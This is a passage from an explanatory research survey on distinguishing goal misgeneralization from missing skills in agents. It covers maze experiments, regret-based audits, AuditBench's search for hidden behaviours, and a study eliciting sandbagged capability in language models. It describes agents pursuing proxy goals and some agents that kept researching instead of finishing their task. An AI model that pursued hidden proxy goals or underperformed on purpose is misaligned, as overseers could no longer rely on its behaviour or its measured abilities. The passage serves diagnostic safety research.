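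One unrelated reference can be enough, because the archive has separate cells for each reference. In a maze with cheese nearby but outside the corner, comparing a corner-seeking mouse with 48 others like it would give a regret estimate of zero every time, while comparing it with a simple program that walks to the cheese would give an estimate close to 1. This is harder to do in football, because nobody has a program that plays well from every position.

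Checkpoints are still useful. If an earlier version of TiZero reliably does better than the finished team from some position, training had already produced enough skill to do better there. The finished team must then have lost a skill or changed what it tries to do. The estimate doesn't show which, but it makes it less likely that TiZero never had the skill.

Using many references can also bring irreducible regret back into the results. In the T-mazes, a reference that always turns left does perfectly in one maze, and one that always turns right does perfectly in the other. An archive with both would record a gap of 1 in each maze for a mouse that flips a coin, although no policy could close both gaps.

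### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Later audits still force diversity, but they mostly use scores other than regret. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, audited robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their search varies object positions, lighting and camera angles. It sorts the environments by the model's internal activity at the start of an episode, so nobody has to choose a feature to sort by, such as the position of the ball. A version that looked only for high failure rates returned environments clustered around a few configurations, as one would expect when environments that expose the most damaging fault fill the store.

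Zhao and colleagues wanted successful attempts for further training, so they set an environment's score to zero if the robot failed all four attempts. This rule tends to exclude faults that always cause failure. Even a robot with a 5% chance of success would fail all four attempts 81% of the time.

In their later tests with a real arm, the gripper often ended up in the same wrong place, such as an empty area to the upper right of the bowl it was supposed to reach. After further training on environments from the search without diversity, it often ended up to the lower right instead. The researchers think the models had overfitted to spatial patterns in their training data. This resembles the corner mouse's behaviour, but the final positions don't show whether the model was heading for a fixed place or misjudging where the bowl was.

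*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a regret-based audit of language-model agents. Each of its test tasks has a reference solution that passes, so an agent can't fail because the task is impossible. It spreads the search by building new tasks in whichever category has the fewest so far. To test an explanation for a failure, it builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the setting, and checks whether the failure recurs. For 48 of the 119 explanations tested this way, the failure never recurred. It recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks for 20 explanations and less often for 26. The other 25 had too few new tasks for a verdict.

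A recurring failure can still come from a goal or a lack of skill. Some of the agents kept researching until the run ended and never wrote the required file. They may have favoured research over finishing, or been unable to judge when to stop.

Other audits use a language model as a judge. *AuditBench* (2026), which tests methods for finding hidden behaviours in language models, includes a tool that ranks about 318 conversations by how concerning and bizarre the judge rates them and keeps the top 50. More alarming behaviours could push one that the judge rated as mild out of the top 50, just as a spiral displaces a proxy goal with slightly lower regret. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids this by giving each suspected behaviour its own scenario and judge, but it can only test for behaviours that someone already suspects.

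*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) extends the diversity search from football to language, using evolutionary search to find varied prompts that elicit undesirable outputs. For language-model agents, regret has mainly been used as a training signal. *SPADE* compares an agent's return with and without a hint, and classifies an environment as intractable if both returns are low. An agent that pursued a different goal in both cases would also get two low returns, so the environment would look too hard.

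Some methods assign a cause to each failure, but only from a list of capabilities. *TRACE* (2026) labels each capability as present, lacking or not applicable in a language-model agent's attempt at a task, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) attributes each failure of a navigation agent to one of four capabilities. Neither scheme has a label for an agent that could have done the task but was pursuing a different goal.

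## What must be measured besides regret to tell a wrong goal from a missing skill?

Suppose a search returns a maze where the cheese is near the bottom-right corner, 40 steps from the mouse, and the mouse's regret is close to the maximum. To call this a goal failure, a tester has to show that the mouse could have reached the cheese and that it was pursuing something else. Regret shows neither, so the tester needs other measurements.

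*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a formal definition that builds in competence. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it meets two conditions:

- In every training distribution, it behaves optimally for the training objective.
- In the new distributions, it does very badly by that objective but behaves optimally for some other one.

The second condition should exclude an agent that simply breaks down in a new environment, but the definition doesn't limit what the other objective can be. Even a lost mouse is optimal under a reward for exactly the moves it makes, so a usable test has to restrict which objectives count. For their examples, Shah and colleagues required the agent to come close to the best possible score on some non-trivial task. Reaching the corner is such a task because the route differs from maze to maze.

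The formal definition, like Langosco and colleagues', doesn't require skill at the intended task in the new environments, so a tester would have to check for that skill separately.

### A two-by-two test

The maze in the example has a long route and cheese outside the corner, so either feature could explain the failure. A tester can tell which one does by varying them one at a time. The table gives made-up success rates for three mice in four groups of mazes.

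| Mouse | Easy route, cheese in corner | Easy route, cheese elsewhere | Hard route, cheese in corner | Hard route, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost mouse | 99% | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Corner mouse | 99% | 5% | 99% | 5% |
| Mouse with both faults | 99% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Leaving discounting aside, regret in each group is one minus the success rate, so the worst regret is 0.95 for all three mice. The lost mouse and the corner mouse also have the same average regret over the four groups, 0.48, but their patterns are easy to tell apart. Harder routes lower the lost mouse's success rate by 94 percentage points, while moving the cheese has no effect on it. The reverse is true of the corner mouse. For the mouse with both faults, each change lowers the average success rate by 47 points.

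The maze that the search returned belongs in the last column, where all three mice do equally badly. The informative mazes are in the two middle columns, and the tester has to build them deliberately. The tester should also draw the mazes in each group at random, since a search would select those where the mouse fails.

The comparison is fair only if moving the cheese doesn't also make the route harder. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ensured this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, walk to a goal square in text mazes, then reflected, rotated or transposed each maze, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes preserve wall density and shortest path length. None had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance, whereas larger mazes and denser walls made it worse.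 The lost mouse would show the same pattern. But if a tester rotated a maze with cheese in the top-left corner, the cheese would end up in a different corner at the same distance from the start, and the corner mouse would miss it.

One kind of skill deficit could still look like a wrong goal. A mouse that wants the cheese but has learned only to move up and left would do well with cheese in the corner and badly with cheese in most other places, much like the corner mouse. To distinguish the two, the tester could add mazes where the cheese is outside the corner but up and to the left of the mouse. The mouse with limited movement would reach that cheese, and the corner mouse would walk past it.

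### Recording what the agent reaches

Success rates don't show what the mouse does when it fails. Brown and Young recorded this behaviour when they offered their agents pairs of coloured shapes. Each training object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, and some agents trained in a maze with a distractor that didn't affect the reward. The first analysis covered 108 agents, and the full set had 298.

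For the tests, the researchers added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 possible objects. Each of the 276 possible pairs was a separate test environment. Every agent played 100 episodes in each environment, in mazes containing both objects. They counted how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it used up its 200 steps without reaching either.

Counting the episodes that end at neither object helps to tell a wrong goal from a missing skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse faces cheese and a dish in 100 mazes. A mouse that seeks the dish might reach the cheese 4 times, the dish 94 times and neither twice. A mouse that can't navigate might reach the cheese 4 times, the dish 4 times and neither 92 times. Both miss the cheese in 96 mazes, so counting only successes wouldn't distinguish them.

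An agent that reaches neither object may still be able to navigate, though. It may not be pursuing either one, since Brown and Young's agents typically did not pursue most of the objects. A useful control is to place the agent's training object in the same kind of maze. If the agent reliably reaches it, the agent can navigate, and its failure to reach unfamiliar objects more likely means that it doesn't pursue them.

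A real preference should also be consistent. If an agent usually chooses a cross over a ring and a ring over a diamond, it should usually choose the cross over the diamond. Brown and Young tested for consistency with the Elo system, which rates chess players from the results of their games. They gave every object a score V for each agent, treating "neither" as another competitor with a score of zero. The predicted chance that the agent chooses object A over object B is

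P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

An object 200 points ahead should therefore win 76% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs predicted the rest with 89.73% accuracy, not counting near-ties, while guessing would be right half the time. Training did not require consistent choices between unfamiliar objects, so this accuracy is good evidence that the agents had something like stable preferences.

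The scores are based on each agent's observed choices, so they describe its preferences without explaining them. In a separate analysis, Brown and Young predicted the choices from the agents' training histories. A model with 57 adjustable settings correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.71% of cases, but they tested it on the same data they had used to fit it. If such predictions also worked in richer environments, a tester could use them to decide which proxy goals to look for. So far they cover only one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history.

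Offering an agent a useless object can reveal an attraction that barely reduces its reward. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some of their mazes, but no door for it to open. The language model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so its regret would have been close to zero. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In other mazes, where one of two equally short routes contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect it learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. A search for high regret would have been unlikely to return either kind of maze.

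### Comparing an agent with its own abilities

Regret compares an agent with the best possible policy, which may be far beyond the agent's abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare it instead with the best that it could do with the abilities it has. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

R is the agent's average return, R₀ is the average return from random actions, and R_c is the average return the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent does everything it can towards the given goal, even if it often fails, and a score of 0 means it does no better than random actions.

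To estimate R_c, the researchers split a task into parts and test each part separately. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, using noisy measurements of block heights. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size but always stacks the two blocks it believes are tallest. If the model's own towers are shorter than the simulated ones, it isn't making full use of its ability to estimate heights. Most of the models tested, which date from early 2025 or before, didn't make full use of their abilities on at least some tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

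The same comparison would separate the two mice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that random moves reach the cheese in 10% of mazes and each mouse reaches it in 30%. Both mice then have a regret of 0.70, ignoring discounting. Suppose also that tests of separate skills indicate that the lost mouse could reach the cheese in at most 30% of mazes and the corner mouse in 90%. The lost mouse then gets a goal-directedness score of 1, and the corner mouse gets 0.25.

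The definition also suggests a way of dividing regret, although Everitt and colleagues do not propose it:

regret = (V\* − R_c) + (R_c − R)

The first bracket is the return the agent can't get, and the second is the return it could get but doesn't. The lost mouse's regret divides into 0.70 and 0, and the corner mouse's into 0.10 and 0.60. Dividing regret into a goal gap and an execution gap failed because the goal gap was the same for every agent. Dividing it into these two brackets depends on measurements of the particular agent and doesn't require the tester to name a proxy.

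However, the second bracket doesn't show why the agent didn't use its full ability. The agent may have pursued another goal, become distracted or made too little effort. The division also depends on how well the tests measure the separate skills. If the tester measured route-finding only in mazes with cheese in the corner, the mouse that can move only up and left would appear to have a route-finding ability that it wasn't using.

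### Replacing one part of the agent at a time

Another approach is to find out which part of the agent went wrong. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* does this for agents that follow written instructions through simulated buildings. Its method, CanTest, divides an agent into perception, memory, planning and decision, and works in three steps:

1. The agent attempts an instruction, and CanTest compares the output of each part with an expected output. For planning, this is the route of an expert program that can see the whole map.
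2. For each error, CanTest replays the episode with the expected output in place of the agent's own, and checks whether the agent now succeeds.
3. It blames the earliest error whose correction turns the failure into a success.

To check the expected outputs, the researchers substituted them for the faulty ones in the failures CanTest had found. This repaired between 81.30% and 96.69% of them, depending on the agent and the part. The rates are less impressive than they look, because CanTest attributes a failure to a part only if a similar substitution has already made the episode succeed.

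CanTest has no category for a wrong goal, so it would misclassify the corner mouse's fault. Suppose that mouse had the same four parts, and that it perceived the cheese correctly, remembered it, planned a perfect route to the corner and followed that route exactly. Its route would differ from the expert's, and substituting the expert's route would take it to the cheese, so CanTest would classify the fault as a planning error. It would do the same for a mouse that tried to plan a route to the cheese and made a mistake. A tester could distinguish these cases by checking where the planned route ends, but CanTest scores only how far the route departs from the expert's.

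If the corner mouse reaches the cheese when given the expert's route, the substitution still shows that it can follow such a route and that the fault must lie in an earlier step. The test requires an expert, and an agent whose parts produce outputs that a tester can read and replace. But the mouse in the cheese experiments is a single neural network with no separate plan to replace.

### Retraining as a test of hidden skill

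To check more directly whether the mouse could have done the task, a tester can retrain it slightly. Under Shah and colleagues' provisional test, a system is capable of a task if a little tuning is enough to get it to do the task. The tuning can be training on a small amount of new data or, for a language model, changing the instructions.

For the mouse, the tester would copy the trained network, then train both the copy and a new, untrained network in mazes with the cheese in varied places. If the copy needs 2,000 episodes to reach the cheese in 90% of unseen mazes and the new network needs 50,000, the original mouse already had most of the necessary skill. The test uses unseen mazes because the copy could otherwise succeed by memorizing routes.

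In Brown and Young's training records, for example, an agent's reward often dropped sharply after a switch to a new goal object, then recovered quickly. Sometimes it didn't drop at all, because the new object had a feature that the agent already pursued. The agents evidently could still navigate and had to learn only where to go.

But quick recovery doesn't prove that the whole skill was already there. The mouse that moves only up and left might learn to move down and right within a few hundred episodes, because it already knows how to follow corridors. There is no obvious point at which retraining stops revealing an old skill and starts teaching a new one, so the tester has to choose a threshold.

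Slow recovery could also reflect either a wrong goal or a missing skill. In Brown and Young's experiments, an earlier preference could hold back a later one. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the cross did. A skilled agent might therefore retrain slowly because its old preference still earns some reward. Similarly, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), further training recovered little of a skill that some of the language models were known to have, so failed retraining doesn't show that a skill is missing.

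### An agent that doesn't perceive the cheese

Some failures involve both a wrong goal and a missing skill. Suppose a mouse never learned to recognize cheese because going to the corner always got it the cheese. It walks competently to the corner, so it appears to have a proxy goal, but it also lacks a skill that the intended goal requires. Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with a similar case, in which an agent may not recognize a coin in a new position and competently goes to the wrong place. Shah and colleagues would classify this failure by how quickly the agent could learn to recognize the coin.

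In CoinRun, an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Their trained agents missed it less often than that, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. This hints that the coin had some influence on them. Trinh and colleagues, however, concluded that their own CoinRun agent probably didn't represent the coin internally.

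Choices between objects can raise the same difficulty. In Brown and Young's mazes, the walls were black, and agents pursued black less than any other feature. Agents trained on a black object tended to look for its shape instead. They may have valued black little, or they may have had trouble telling black objects from walls. A consistent ranking of objects fits either explanation.

One way to tell a wrong goal from a missing skill is to examine what the agent represents internally. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from a language model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps showed roughly where the model and the goal were but showed the walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, with a range from 37.4% to 88.4% depending on maze size and wall density. In many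 of its failures, the model may therefore have been heading for the intended goal with a faulty picture of the maze.

Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. It is also uncertain whether the model uses the information the probe finds. The researchers could change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, but only when they altered every layer at once.

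A similar probe could help diagnose the corner mouse, if it worked there. If the reconstructed map showed the cheese in its true position while the mouse walked to the corner, a wrong goal would be the better explanation. If the map always showed the cheese in the corner, the mouse would be pursuing the right goal with faulty perception. If the cheese didn't appear on the map at all, the case would remain mixed.

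An agent can also appear to have the wrong goal when it lacks the skill to tell which targets are possible. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by generating target states and then trying to reach them. Most such agents accept the targets they generate, even impossible ones, and this leads to delusional plans. Zhao trained an extra component to estimate whether a target was reachable, and rejecting the unreachable ones significantly improved performance.

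### Several goals can fit the same behaviour

Even when a tester has shown that the mouse is skilled and goes to the corner, the mouse's goal may be uncertain. It might be to reach the corner, to move up and left until walls block the way, or to reach the place where it last found cheese. Shah and colleagues accept that more than one goal can be consistent with an agent's behaviour in a given setting, and they don't require the agent to represent its goal internally. To separate the possible goals, the tester needs mazes in which they require different moves. For example, a maze with a dead end up and to the left of the mouse, and the corner reachable only by another route, would separate the first two.

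An agent's goal can also lie between the intended one and the suspected proxy. Shah and colleagues place the goal of some of their agents in the middle of a spectrum because those agents collected too many shields but still collected some apples. A measure of how strongly an agent is drawn to the proxy describes such a case better than a yes-or-no verdict on whether it has the proxy goal.

Most of these tests, like Abdel Sadek and colleagues' measurements of proxy returns, also depend on someone suspecting the right proxy. For example, the two-by-two test works only if the tester thinks to vary the cheese's position.

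The tester could run a separate two-by-two test for every feature, but this would miss a proxy that appears only under a particular combination of settings. If high-regret levels share a feature that is rare among random levels, that feature is a natural one to test first.
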